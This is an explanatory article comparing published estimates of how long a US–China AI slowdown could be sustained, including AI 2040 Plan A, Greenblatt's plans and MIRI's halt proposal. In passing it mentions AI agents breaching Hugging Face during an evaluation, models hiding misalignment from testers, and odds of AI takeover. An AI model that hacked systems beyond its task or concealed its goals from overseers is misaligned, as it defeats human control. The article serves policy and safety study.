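# How many years could an international AI slowdown be sustained?

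## What does it mean for an AI slowdown to last a number of years?

An AI slowdown is an agreed reduction in how fast AI capabilities advance. Companies could agree on one among themselves, but proposals for a slowdown of many years usually depend on a deal between the United States and China, where the leading developers are. The aim is to delay superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario AI 2027, is a response to that letter. "Pacing" in these texts means roughly what "slowdown" means here.

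People want the time mainly for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as humans intend. In a race, a company that stops to study its models loses ground to its competitors, so this research gets only whatever time is left over. People disagree about how much more time it needs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that getting the risk very small takes many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with help from AI systems.

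The value of a slowdown also depends on what people can do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because the models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Models in 2026 do misbehave in ways worth studying. During a cybersecurity evaluation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman wanted to slow down to give society the time it may need to harden itself against each new level of capability, rather than to work on alignment.

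The timing matters because AI now does part of the research that improves AI. Better models write code and run experiments faster, which speeds up the development of still better models. Amodei says that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mostly for this reason. If AI systems take over the research entirely, the result could be an intelligence explosion, in which years of ordinary progress fit into months. The AI Futures Project works through an example in which 1.5 years pass, at full speed, between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It supposes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover on that path, and about 40% if the United States slows down as far as it can while staying ahead of China. These numbers are illustrative, but the worry is that the most dangerous period may also be the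 shortest.

### Halts, caps and slower speeds

A halt is a slowdown in which the permitted speed is zero. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version, the government requires companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers. The companies keep earning money but cannot train new frontier models. Some progress would still continue, because companies could stockpile data for later training and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

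Under a capability cap, the parties agree not to exceed a certain level of AI ability for a time. Development below that level can continue at any speed, so a cap well above today's models changes nothing at first, then works like a halt once models reach it.

A slower permitted pace lets capabilities keep rising, and regulators could impose it in several ways. They could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Or they could allow companies to use AI in their research only if it finished training some months earlier (the AI Futures Project suggests nine). The computing rule adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, whereas the age rule slows progress little at that stage and much more later, when the newest models would have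 contributed most to the research.

A single plan can use more than one of these. In AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at top-expert-level AI, about as able as the best human experts across fields. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says the years at that level are for solving alignment, with the capped AI systems doing much of the research.

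### Why the limits usually fall on chips and data centers

Developers make AI more capable mainly by using more compute and by finding better methods. Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI. Researchers often measure it in H100-equivalents (H100e), where 1 H100e is the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. Better methods reach the same ability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. The gains from compute and methods multiply, so if methods become four times as efficient, 10,000 chips can do what 40,000 did before.

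Of the two, compute is much easier to control. Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few companies design AI chips, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and that only a few factories can make them, including TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China. Most of the chips go into data centers that draw as much electricity as entire power plants produce, and sales records help trace the rest. Inspectors can count chips, and with the right equipment they can check what the chips are doing.

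Unlike hardware, a better algorithm has no physical footprint. A researcher can carry it to another company in their head, and a foreign government can steal it without anyone noticing. Because algorithms are so hard to control, most plans begin by limiting hardware, but those limits weaken over time as better algorithms let the permitted chips, and any hidden ones, do more.

### Agreement length, delay gained and usable time

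"A ten-year slowdown" can refer to three different quantities. The first is how long the agreement holds, from when its limits start to bind until they lapse or someone breaks them. The second is how much later superintelligence arrives than it would have without the slowdown. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, describes a ten-year delay, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. The third is the usable research time, during which people can do the work they wanted the slowdown for.

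Simple arithmetic connects the first two. Suppose that progress runs at 1/s of its normal speed for T years. In that time the field advances as far as it would normally have advanced in T/s years. Everything that comes afterwards is therefore late by the difference:

delay gained = T − T/s = T(1 − 1/s)

If an agreement lasts ten years (T = 10) and slows progress to a fifth of its normal speed (s = 5), developers make two years' worth of normal progress in that time, a delay of 8 years. Over the same decade, half speed gives a delay of 5 years, a tenth of normal speed gives 9, and a complete halt gives 10. Moving from a fifth of normal speed to a complete halt therefore adds only two years of delay, while extending the agreement by five years at a fifth of normal speed would add four.

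The formula holds only if T counts the years in which the limits actually slow progress, which can be fewer than the years since the signing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring data centers should take one to two years to get ready. If progress ran at full speed for the first two years of a ten-year agreement and at a fifth of that speed for the other eight, the delay would be 6.4 years.

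Superintelligence must also still be out of reach when the agreement ends. If it was one year away at normal speed when the slowdown began, then at a fifth of that speed it arrives after five years, a delay of four years, even if the agreement was meant to run for ten. Progress must then return to its normal speed and no faster. It may well go faster if developers have built up an overhang, a stock of compute or methods that they could not use during the slowdown but can use as soon as it ends.

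Under a capability cap, the delay begins only when developers reach the cap. If they go at full speed and reach it four years into a ten-year agreement, the delay is six years.

Usable research time has no such formula, because it depends on when the time comes. The AI Futures Project values time late in an intelligence explosion far more than time early on, because the risk of going too fast is greater later and AI systems can help more with alignment and governance. If the models worth studying appear only at the start of the sixth year of a ten-year agreement, researchers who need them have five years to work with them, even though the agreement may delay AI development by eight years. Researchers also need compute. The AI Futures Project warns that if governments had to halt AI development internationally without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while,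 leaving alignment researchers with plenty of time but very little compute for experiments.

### Six weeks of waiting, a few days of delay

In November 2026, Anthropic provided a small real example of a slowdown when it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also called for US legislation built on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over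 safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

A day later, Lifland published an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the postponement delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. By the formula, a delay of 2 to 3 days out of 42 means that progress continued at about 93 to 95% of its normal speed.

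The two numbers differ so much because Anthropic paused only one activity while research went on. Its staff could still run experiments and look for better methods, with help from existing models, and use whatever they found by January in the postponed run. They could also continue with post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to carry out tasks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI on a par with the best human AI researchers. Their paper, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discusses a different measure, a limit on how well pretrained models may predict text. If they are right about post-training, a pause in pretraining does not block the fastest route to such an AI.

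Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", which is fair relative to the gaps between developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei makes this comparison, writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that pauses for six weeks can give up a good part of its lead and still barely delay the date at which somebody builds a dangerous system.

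Waiting periods have a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland modeled both versions. Gould and Bostock (2026) also modeled both in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which estimated the delay to superintelligence ("ASI").

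| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The later delays are longer than the wait itself because the rule applies to each new model and the lost time adds up. They are still short because researchers keep working during each wait with a model that is only slightly older. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of an intelligence explosion, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm either set. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and for the longer wait he generously assumed that it started in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Even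 so, as Gould and Bostock point out, neither version comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

Anthropic was also acting alone, so its postponement did not bind other developers. If it had stopped all its research, competitors a few months behind would soon have passed it. When the company raised the idea of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI earlier, it said that the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

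A country acting alone has more room to slow down than a company, but not much. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted, so a purely domestic slowdown gains about a year at most. The group says an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Lifland's main complaint about Amodei's essay is therefore that it contains little about international coordination, without which a slowdown of many years is hardly possible.

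## Which estimates have been published, and what kind of number is each?

Estimates published between 2024 and 2026 for slowdowns involving several countries range from about a year and a half to "potentially decades", much longer than the weeks or months a single company can gain. The estimates differ partly because the authors disagree about the world, but also because they were answering different questions, and few of them were making predictions.

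A forecast is what its author expects to happen, so events can prove it wrong. A model output is calculated from a set of equations and the inputs somebody chose for them. A planning assumption is an amount of time that an author supposes is available in order to work out how best to use it. A design target is the length of slowdown that a proposal's measures are meant to achieve. Each calls for a different kind of criticism. For example, it would be a serious objection to a 20-year design target that the measures would fail after three years even if every government adopted them, but not that governments are unlikely to adopt them.

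### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five scenarios that differ mainly in how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, later worked on AI 2040, which has "Plan A" in its title.

In Plan A, countries reach a strong international agreement, which gives about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled move to more capable AI. Plan B has no such agreement, but the US government secures one to three years of lead time that developers can use for safety. In Plan C, the government does little, and the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for alignment. It then hands the work over to AI systems, quickly and perhaps in a "janky" way. Plan D is roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company try to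 get safety measures adopted with little compute or support. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Chance of this scenario | Risk of AI takeover in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | practically none | 45% | 45% |
| E | none | 15% | 75% |

Greenblatt assumes the lengths of time so that he can ask what people should work on under each plan, but he forecasts the plans' probabilities. He gives Plan A 5%, the lowest of the five, and Plans D and E together 60%. His median case is no slowdown. If we use the midpoint of each range, the probability-weighted average is about ten months of time for safety work, and six of those months come from Plan A. So Greenblatt is a poor source for the claim that a slowdown would last ten years.

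Multiplying each plan's chance by its risk and adding the results gives an overall takeover risk of about 38%. Plan D accounts for 20 percentage points of that and Plan A for about a third of a point, which helps explain why Greenblatt's analysis favors working mainly on Plans C and D. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA, objects in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) that the framework treats political will as fixed, when people can try to change it. The table shows roughly how much that could matter. If campaigners could turn every Plan D world into a Plan C world, the overall risk would fall from 38% to 27%. Segerie does this kind of advocacy for a living and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

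The risk falls from 45% in Plan D to 7% in Plan A, but the table can't show how much of that drop comes from Plan A's ten extra years, because Plan A also has far more investment in safety and much less racing. Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. Segerie reports that Greenblatt's figures for AI 2040 put the risk at about 19% in Plan A and still about 45% in Plan D. On those figures, an agreement would remove 58% of the risk, compared with 84% before. Removing 84% now requires a near-ideal version of the plan.

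Segerie's objection to Plan B bears more directly on how many years are available. If China does not slow down, the United States can spend one to three years on safety only if it is that far ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an American lead of about seven months. Segerie's argument implied a takeover risk near 75% in Plan B, as high as in Plan E. Greenblatt replied briefly that the United States could sabotage Chinese AI companies. Segerie then put the dispute to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which suggested 27%, with a range from 15% to 45%. The exact figure is weak evidence, because Segerie had asked for a number more accurate than Greenblatt's 13%, which encouraged a different answer. Still, Segerie seems right that Plan B needs more lead time than the United States has, so the government would have to create it by holding competitors back.

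The shorter assumptions still matter to people who hope for more time. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen also drafted an alignment roadmap as a supplement to AI 2040. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap covers what a responsible company should do in a Plan C scenario, in which the company has months.

### Twenty years, or as long as it takes

Most of the large numbers are design targets. One is the ten-year delay in AI 2040, which Larsen described in Axios' *First look* (2026) as "maybe a decade or so". *A Narrow Path*, published by the nonprofit ControlAI in 2024, is more definite. It begins with national laws and institutions meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between countries or rogue developers. People would work toward transformative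 AI that stays under human control only after that.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, called the 20-year figure "essentially a forcing function" in an October 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. People writing a plan that aims only to gain "more time" can include any measure that might help a little, but a target of 20 years makes them ask whether they expect the whole set of measures to last that long.

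Miotti said the number is 20, rather than 5 or 50, mostly because governments are slow. Countries would have to build new international institutions, and scientists would have to develop a way of measuring intelligence that lets them predict what an AI system will be able to do before anyone builds it. Such projects tend to overrun, and these would have to finish on time. Miotti thought that people could finish in less than 20 years if they sped up the whole process, and knew some who considered 20 years too short and others who considered it too long. The 20 years is a target rather than a calculated estimate, and 15 or 25 years would have served the same purpose.

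Preventing superintelligence for 20 years would also delay it by less than 20 years. In 2024, ControlAI expected superintelligence in 3 to 15 years, which would make the delay 5 to 17 years. AI development would continue in the meantime, and Miotti expected AI to automate the vast majority of labor even without superintelligence.

A year later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a halt of no fixed length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, with limits on both AI training and AI research. The halt would last until people can build superintelligence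 safely, a wait the paper describes as "potentially decades".

They want to prepare for such a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, they write, but it might not be enough. Leaders who prepare for decades can still end the halt early if the problem turns out to be easier. Even if alignment were solved quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with other problems, including mass unemployment, misuse, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

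Much of the difference between one decade and several depends on how much of the alignment research AI does. In AI 2040, top-expert-level AI does a large part of it. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, which leaves most of the work to people. They discuss the objection that a short pause might be enough if AI could do the research, and reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but they are more dangerous to build, and researchers might not be able to trust their work. Decades could be far longer than necessary if this reply is too pessimistic, but if it is right, a decade may be too short and the AI systems meant to speed up the research would themselves be a danger.

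The MIRI proposal also depends on an early start. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believed that it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", wording they kept from an earlier version when the proposal appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. In a talk the previous August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) explained why the date matters. As long as people do most AI research, inspectors can keep track of the relatively few researchers who are good enough to matter. Once AI systems do most of it, inspectors have to find out whether anyone is running existing models to do research, which is much harder. AI was already speeding up AI research in 2026, so the situation that the agreement was designed for is disappearing.

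Scher and colleagues want countries to lift their proposed agreement once certain conditions hold, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a development project that the whole world can monitor. They do not predict that the agreement would last for decades, and they concede that keeping the halt going for as long as necessary "may not be practical". A covert project in a member country could break the halt, and so could a country outside the agreement. Leaders who suspect a covert project might cancel the agreement and try to build superintelligence themselves.

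### What happens on the last day

The number of years in a treaty means little without the rule for what happens when they end. The philosopher Toby Ord would not set a number. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he prefers a moratorium to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause. Under a moratorium, it stays stopped until society decides there is a compelling case for restarting.

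Finke chooses a fixed term of five years, with a two-year extension. The signatories, in this example the NATO members and China, would cap the compute that anyone may use to train an AI. At the start, they would also set up an organization to specify the conditions for relaxing the cap after the fixed term. Everyone can tell when a fixed term is over, and governments are used to treaties that work this way. But developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last year or two preparing for a burst of training, so regulators may have to tighten the rules toward the end.

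Finke's draft also lets a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period was chosen in case a country that had been far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and begins building a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would have just enough time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. The notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. It also means that, despite the five years, a member can never be sure that the others will stay for more than the next four months.

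An agreement without an end date would not be permanent either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent. A single country may also be able to leave if circumstances change fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Such changes are hard to predict, but Finke considers it likely that a country outside the agreement would get a realistic chance to overtake its members.

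### A model in which the agreement runs out of time

The most exact figures come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan modeled a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. If one cheats by secretly restarting development, the other has a limited time to discover this and respond before the cheater's advantage becomes decisive. Gan calls this time the response window. The shorter it is, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. Cooperation makes sense for both only while that monitoring costs no more than either gains from the pause.

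Even if nobody cheats, the window shrinks, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the speed of research grows with the square root of compute. After t months of pause, this gives:

compute = starting compute × 2^(t/6)

research speed = starting research speed × 2^(t/12)

After two years, each country has 16 times as many chips and could do research four times as fast as when the pause began. The models are no better, but a country that restarts in secret gets ahead much sooner. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with its frozen rival, compared with only 5.74 months after two years. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive once this catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

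This date depends heavily on the terms. If both countries commit to extra safety research and each can verify that the other does it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the pause never makes sense. Similar countries also have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, which is below the critical window of the main example.

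Doubling the cost of monitoring therefore cuts the answer from 18.9 months to zero, and nobody knows what that cost would be. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and takes several of them, including the six-month lag and the 12 months to catch up, from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so the model is not independent evidence for those values. The model also gives a date after which voluntary cooperation is no longer worthwhile. The countries could still end up racing before then, because racing is a stable outcome throughout.

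The mechanism is more useful than the dates, because it shows that a pause on capabilities gets harder to sustain every month if both sides can keep accumulating chips, even if everyone complies. AI 2040 includes a five-year pause at top-expert-level AI, about twice as long as Gan's most favorable example. If an agreement also stopped compute growth, the assumption that makes the window shrink would no longer hold.

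### Forecasts, and doubts about the start

The real forecasts are mostly short, and they concern slowdowns that some countries don't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Both figures are based on the current gaps between developers. They measure the time until another developer reaches today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far superintelligence lies beyond that.

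For an American halt, the AI Futures Project expects about a year, which may be more compatible with the MIRI figure than the apparent factor of two suggests. A follower learns a lot from the leader, and once the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn. In Gan's example, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress this way, so it takes a year to make up a six-month lag. Without any slowdown, there would be even less time for safety. Scher thinks a plan of racing to beat China leaves "only a couple months" to solve all the safety problems.

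An international slowdown might not begin at all. AI 2040 requires an agreement between the United States and China by 2029, but Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither country was worried enough to agree to a halt. Segerie counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. That is still only about 7% of the total, and discussing the danger doesn't mean they would support a treaty.

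Some critics see this as the main problem with the longer estimates. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits, and who can inspect facilities with military links. Séb Krier, another critic, mocked the idea that it would be "surprisingly easy" to get the rest of the world on board. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI 2040 team answered that the quotation has to be read in context and that their plan requires less than Krier supposes. Under the plan, regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research practices, and private companies would work out alignment step by step.

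Friedman's point is a good reason not to treat the decade in AI 2040 as a forecast. It doesn't show that the decade is a bad target, since people can sensibly plan for a case they consider unlikely. The two sides may also roughly agree on the odds, since Greenblatt gave a strong international agreement a 5% chance nine months before AI 2040 came out.

### The estimates side by side

The lengths in this table measure different things. Gould and Bostock and AI 2040 give the delay to superintelligence, the forecasts give the time until a rival catches up, and most of the others give the time an agreement or a lead would last.

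| Author and date | Length | Kind of number | Starting conditions | What would end the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gould and Bostock, 2026 | 126 days | Model output | Companies wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research | Superintelligence arrives despite the rule |
| Greenblatt, October 2025, Plan C | 2 to 9 months | Planning assumption | The leading company is willing to spend its lead | The lead runs out |
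| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | About 6 months | Forecast | The United States pauses alone | A Chinese company catches up |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | About 1 year | Forecast | The United States halts alone | China catches up |
| Greenblatt, October 2025, Plan B | 1 to 3 years | Planning assumption | The US government secures a lead | The lead runs out |
| Gan, November 2026 | 18.9 to 31.8 months | Model output | Two rivals pause and monitor each other while their compute grows | Cheating becomes too fast to deter at a worthwhile cost |
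| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | A couple of years | Forecast | The United States and China pause without global enforcement | The next closest country catches up |
| Finke, July 2026 | 5 years, with a 2-year extension | Design target | NATO members and China cap training compute | A new organization's conditions, or withdrawal with 4 months' notice |
| Greenblatt, October 2025, Plan A | About 10 years | Planning assumption, with a 5% chance | A strong international agreement | A slow, controlled move to more capable AI |
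| AI 2040, July 2026 | 10 years | Design target | A verified US–China deal by 2029 | The parties resume development in 2040 |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | 20 years | Design target | Countries adopt laws and build institutions against superintelligence | Rivalry between countries or rogue developers, if the institutions fail |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Potentially decades | Design target | The United States and China lead a worldwide halt | Agreed safety conditions, or else a covert project or a country outside the agreement |
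| Ord | No fixed length | Design target | A moratorium | Society decides that there is a compelling case for resuming |

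## Why does the AI 2040 plan aim for about a decade?

AI 2040: Plan A, published in July 2026, is the most detailed case for a ten-year slowdown. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. They describe each year up to 2040 and explain the details in more than a dozen supplements. According to Astral Codex Ten, they assume that the US government makes only good decisions, while other governments act in their own interest and cheat when that benefits them.

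Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at only 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. He recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

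In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the United States and China did nothing. Instead, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the next president makes a deal with China in 2029, according to the blogger Zvi's review, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. AI development then stops for a while. The two countries trace their chips, move them into data centers that both can inspect, and install monitoring equipment.

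From the early 2030s, the existing AI companies train stronger models in those data centers, under the ceiling that both governments raise together. Around 2035 they reach top-expert-level AI and pause. These AI systems then do alignment research, along with much of the world's other work. Around 2040, people become confident enough in the systems to give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. Astral Codex Ten allows about ten years for the pause, but the scenario's dates leave only about five.

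The agreement lasts eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, and delays superintelligence by ten. By the formula for delay gained, progress must average one eleventh of its normal speed. Normal speed here is the speed of an intelligence explosion, so the slowed progress can still be very fast by today's standards. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, according to 80,000 Hours. Countries eventually have to cap economic growth at one doubling a year.

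The ten-year figure also depends on the assumption that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, which many people dispute. If it would otherwise arrive in 2035, reaching it in 2040 would be a delay of only five years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI, finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be anywhere near all-powerful. Zvi expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050 without the plan.

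Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours. By that estimate, there is an even chance that this happens before the United States and China sign anything. He has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that slowing the United States would slow China as well, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones.

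### More chips, fewer new algorithms

Once the monitoring works, AI 2040 would let companies build huge numbers of new data centers while regulators hold back algorithmic progress, so that most of the gain in capabilities comes from compute. Most other plans limit hardware instead.

The AI 2040 plan relies on adding compute rather than improving algorithms for two main reasons. One is that a better algorithm helps anyone who learns of it, including people running a covert project, while a new data center helps only those who can use it. Suppose the permitted developers need the equivalent of 100 times as much compute to reach the cap. If they add chips, a covert project with a fixed stock of chips gains nothing. If they instead use better methods, and those leak, the covert project also becomes 100 times as effective. An author called this a main reason in the comments on the AI Futures Project's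 announcement.

The other reason is that a hardware buildup can be reversed. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the data centers that the other had built under it, but nobody can make researchers forget an algorithm. AI 2040 favors compute only if the deal includes this threat. Without it, the added compute would create the sort of overhang that makes a broken agreement dangerous.

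It is less clear how regulators would slow algorithmic progress. AI 2040 proposes "total research transparency", which would require companies to publish what happens in their research data centers, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations would stay private. Competitors could copy any discovery immediately, so a company would earn little from its own discoveries and would probably invest less in research.

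That incentive may be weak. Many researchers like to publish, and AI companies used to let them publish to recruit them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reports that Dean found this argument compelling when he heard it on a podcast. Dean conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators, not on transparency alone.

Another commenter doubts that regulators could manage it, and thinks that this kind of regulation would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company, with the approval of a lenient national regulator, publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become smarter, but standard tests don't show it. By the time the small American agency has opened talks with its Indian counterpart, companies in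 Europe and the United States have copied the technique. Months later, signs emerge that it makes models more inclined to scheme, and the president has to persuade a group of world leaders to have it removed.

At half speed, a decade would still bring five years' worth of new methods, on top of the gains from new chips. The factor of two is a guess, and the commenter grants that AI assistants could help the regulators. I still find the story more worrying for the plan than the factor of two, because every official in the story behaves fairly reasonably.

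### Why not three years, and why not thirty?

The slowdown has a lower limit because alignment is difficult. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three months is nowhere near enough and that even a year probably isn't. Researchers can't find every fault by testing, because a capable model that notices its own misalignment may hide it until it no longer needs to. Developers will probably have to stop and redo part of the training several times on the way to superintelligence. Safety measures also take time, for example if a safer method needs a longer training run.

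Kokotajlo isn't sure that even a decade would be enough to solve alignment, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if people did all the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years. The plan therefore allows about five years to build such AIs carefully and another five for them to do the research. If they haven't solved alignment by then, the pause can continue indefinitely.

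2040 isn't a deadline. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says that superintelligence follows so quickly after the handover "just for narrative flow". He would give the aligned AI systems until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure. According to Zvi, the authors would prefer a slower handover than the one in their scenario.

But Alexander sees four reasons not to plan on waiting much longer than a decade or two before the handover. These are his own opinions, which the AI Futures Project hasn't officially endorsed.

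Alexander worries most that the deal will fall apart. The nuclear arms treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades, until New START broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the parties should get what they want from an AI agreement "within a decade or two". His examples would fit an agreement of five years or thirty about as well.

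Alexander's second reason is the risk of a covert project. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and he reports its estimate that a country secretly using those chips would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Technology also gets cheaper. A model that takes a city-sized data center to train today might one day need only the hardware of a university department, and then anyone could hide a dangerous project. Governments could slow this trend somewhat with little sacrifice, but Alexander thinks stopping it might require authoritarian-seeming measures or a general economic slowdown. He expects the problem to become pressing within a few decades.

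Finally, the world faces other dangers while it waits, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). Advanced AI might help prevent them. Suppose these dangers carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. Waiting another year then makes sense only if the extra research lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.2 percentage points. The early years of research might easily do that, but later years might not. Alexander doesn't calculate when waiting stops being worthwhile, but puts it at "decades and not centuries".

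Only the first two reasons point to a limit near ten years. Cheaper technology and other risks would allow a slowdown of several decades. Someone who thinks governments can keep an agreement together and find hidden chips therefore has much less reason to hurry.

### Plan S and the case for a longer wait

AI 2040 also describes a "Plan S", in which countries shut down the development of more capable AI. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement discuss a version meant to gain more than 25 years. AI 2040 doesn't recommend Plan S, on the grounds that it would be unstable and hard to get support for, but one of its authors wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A".

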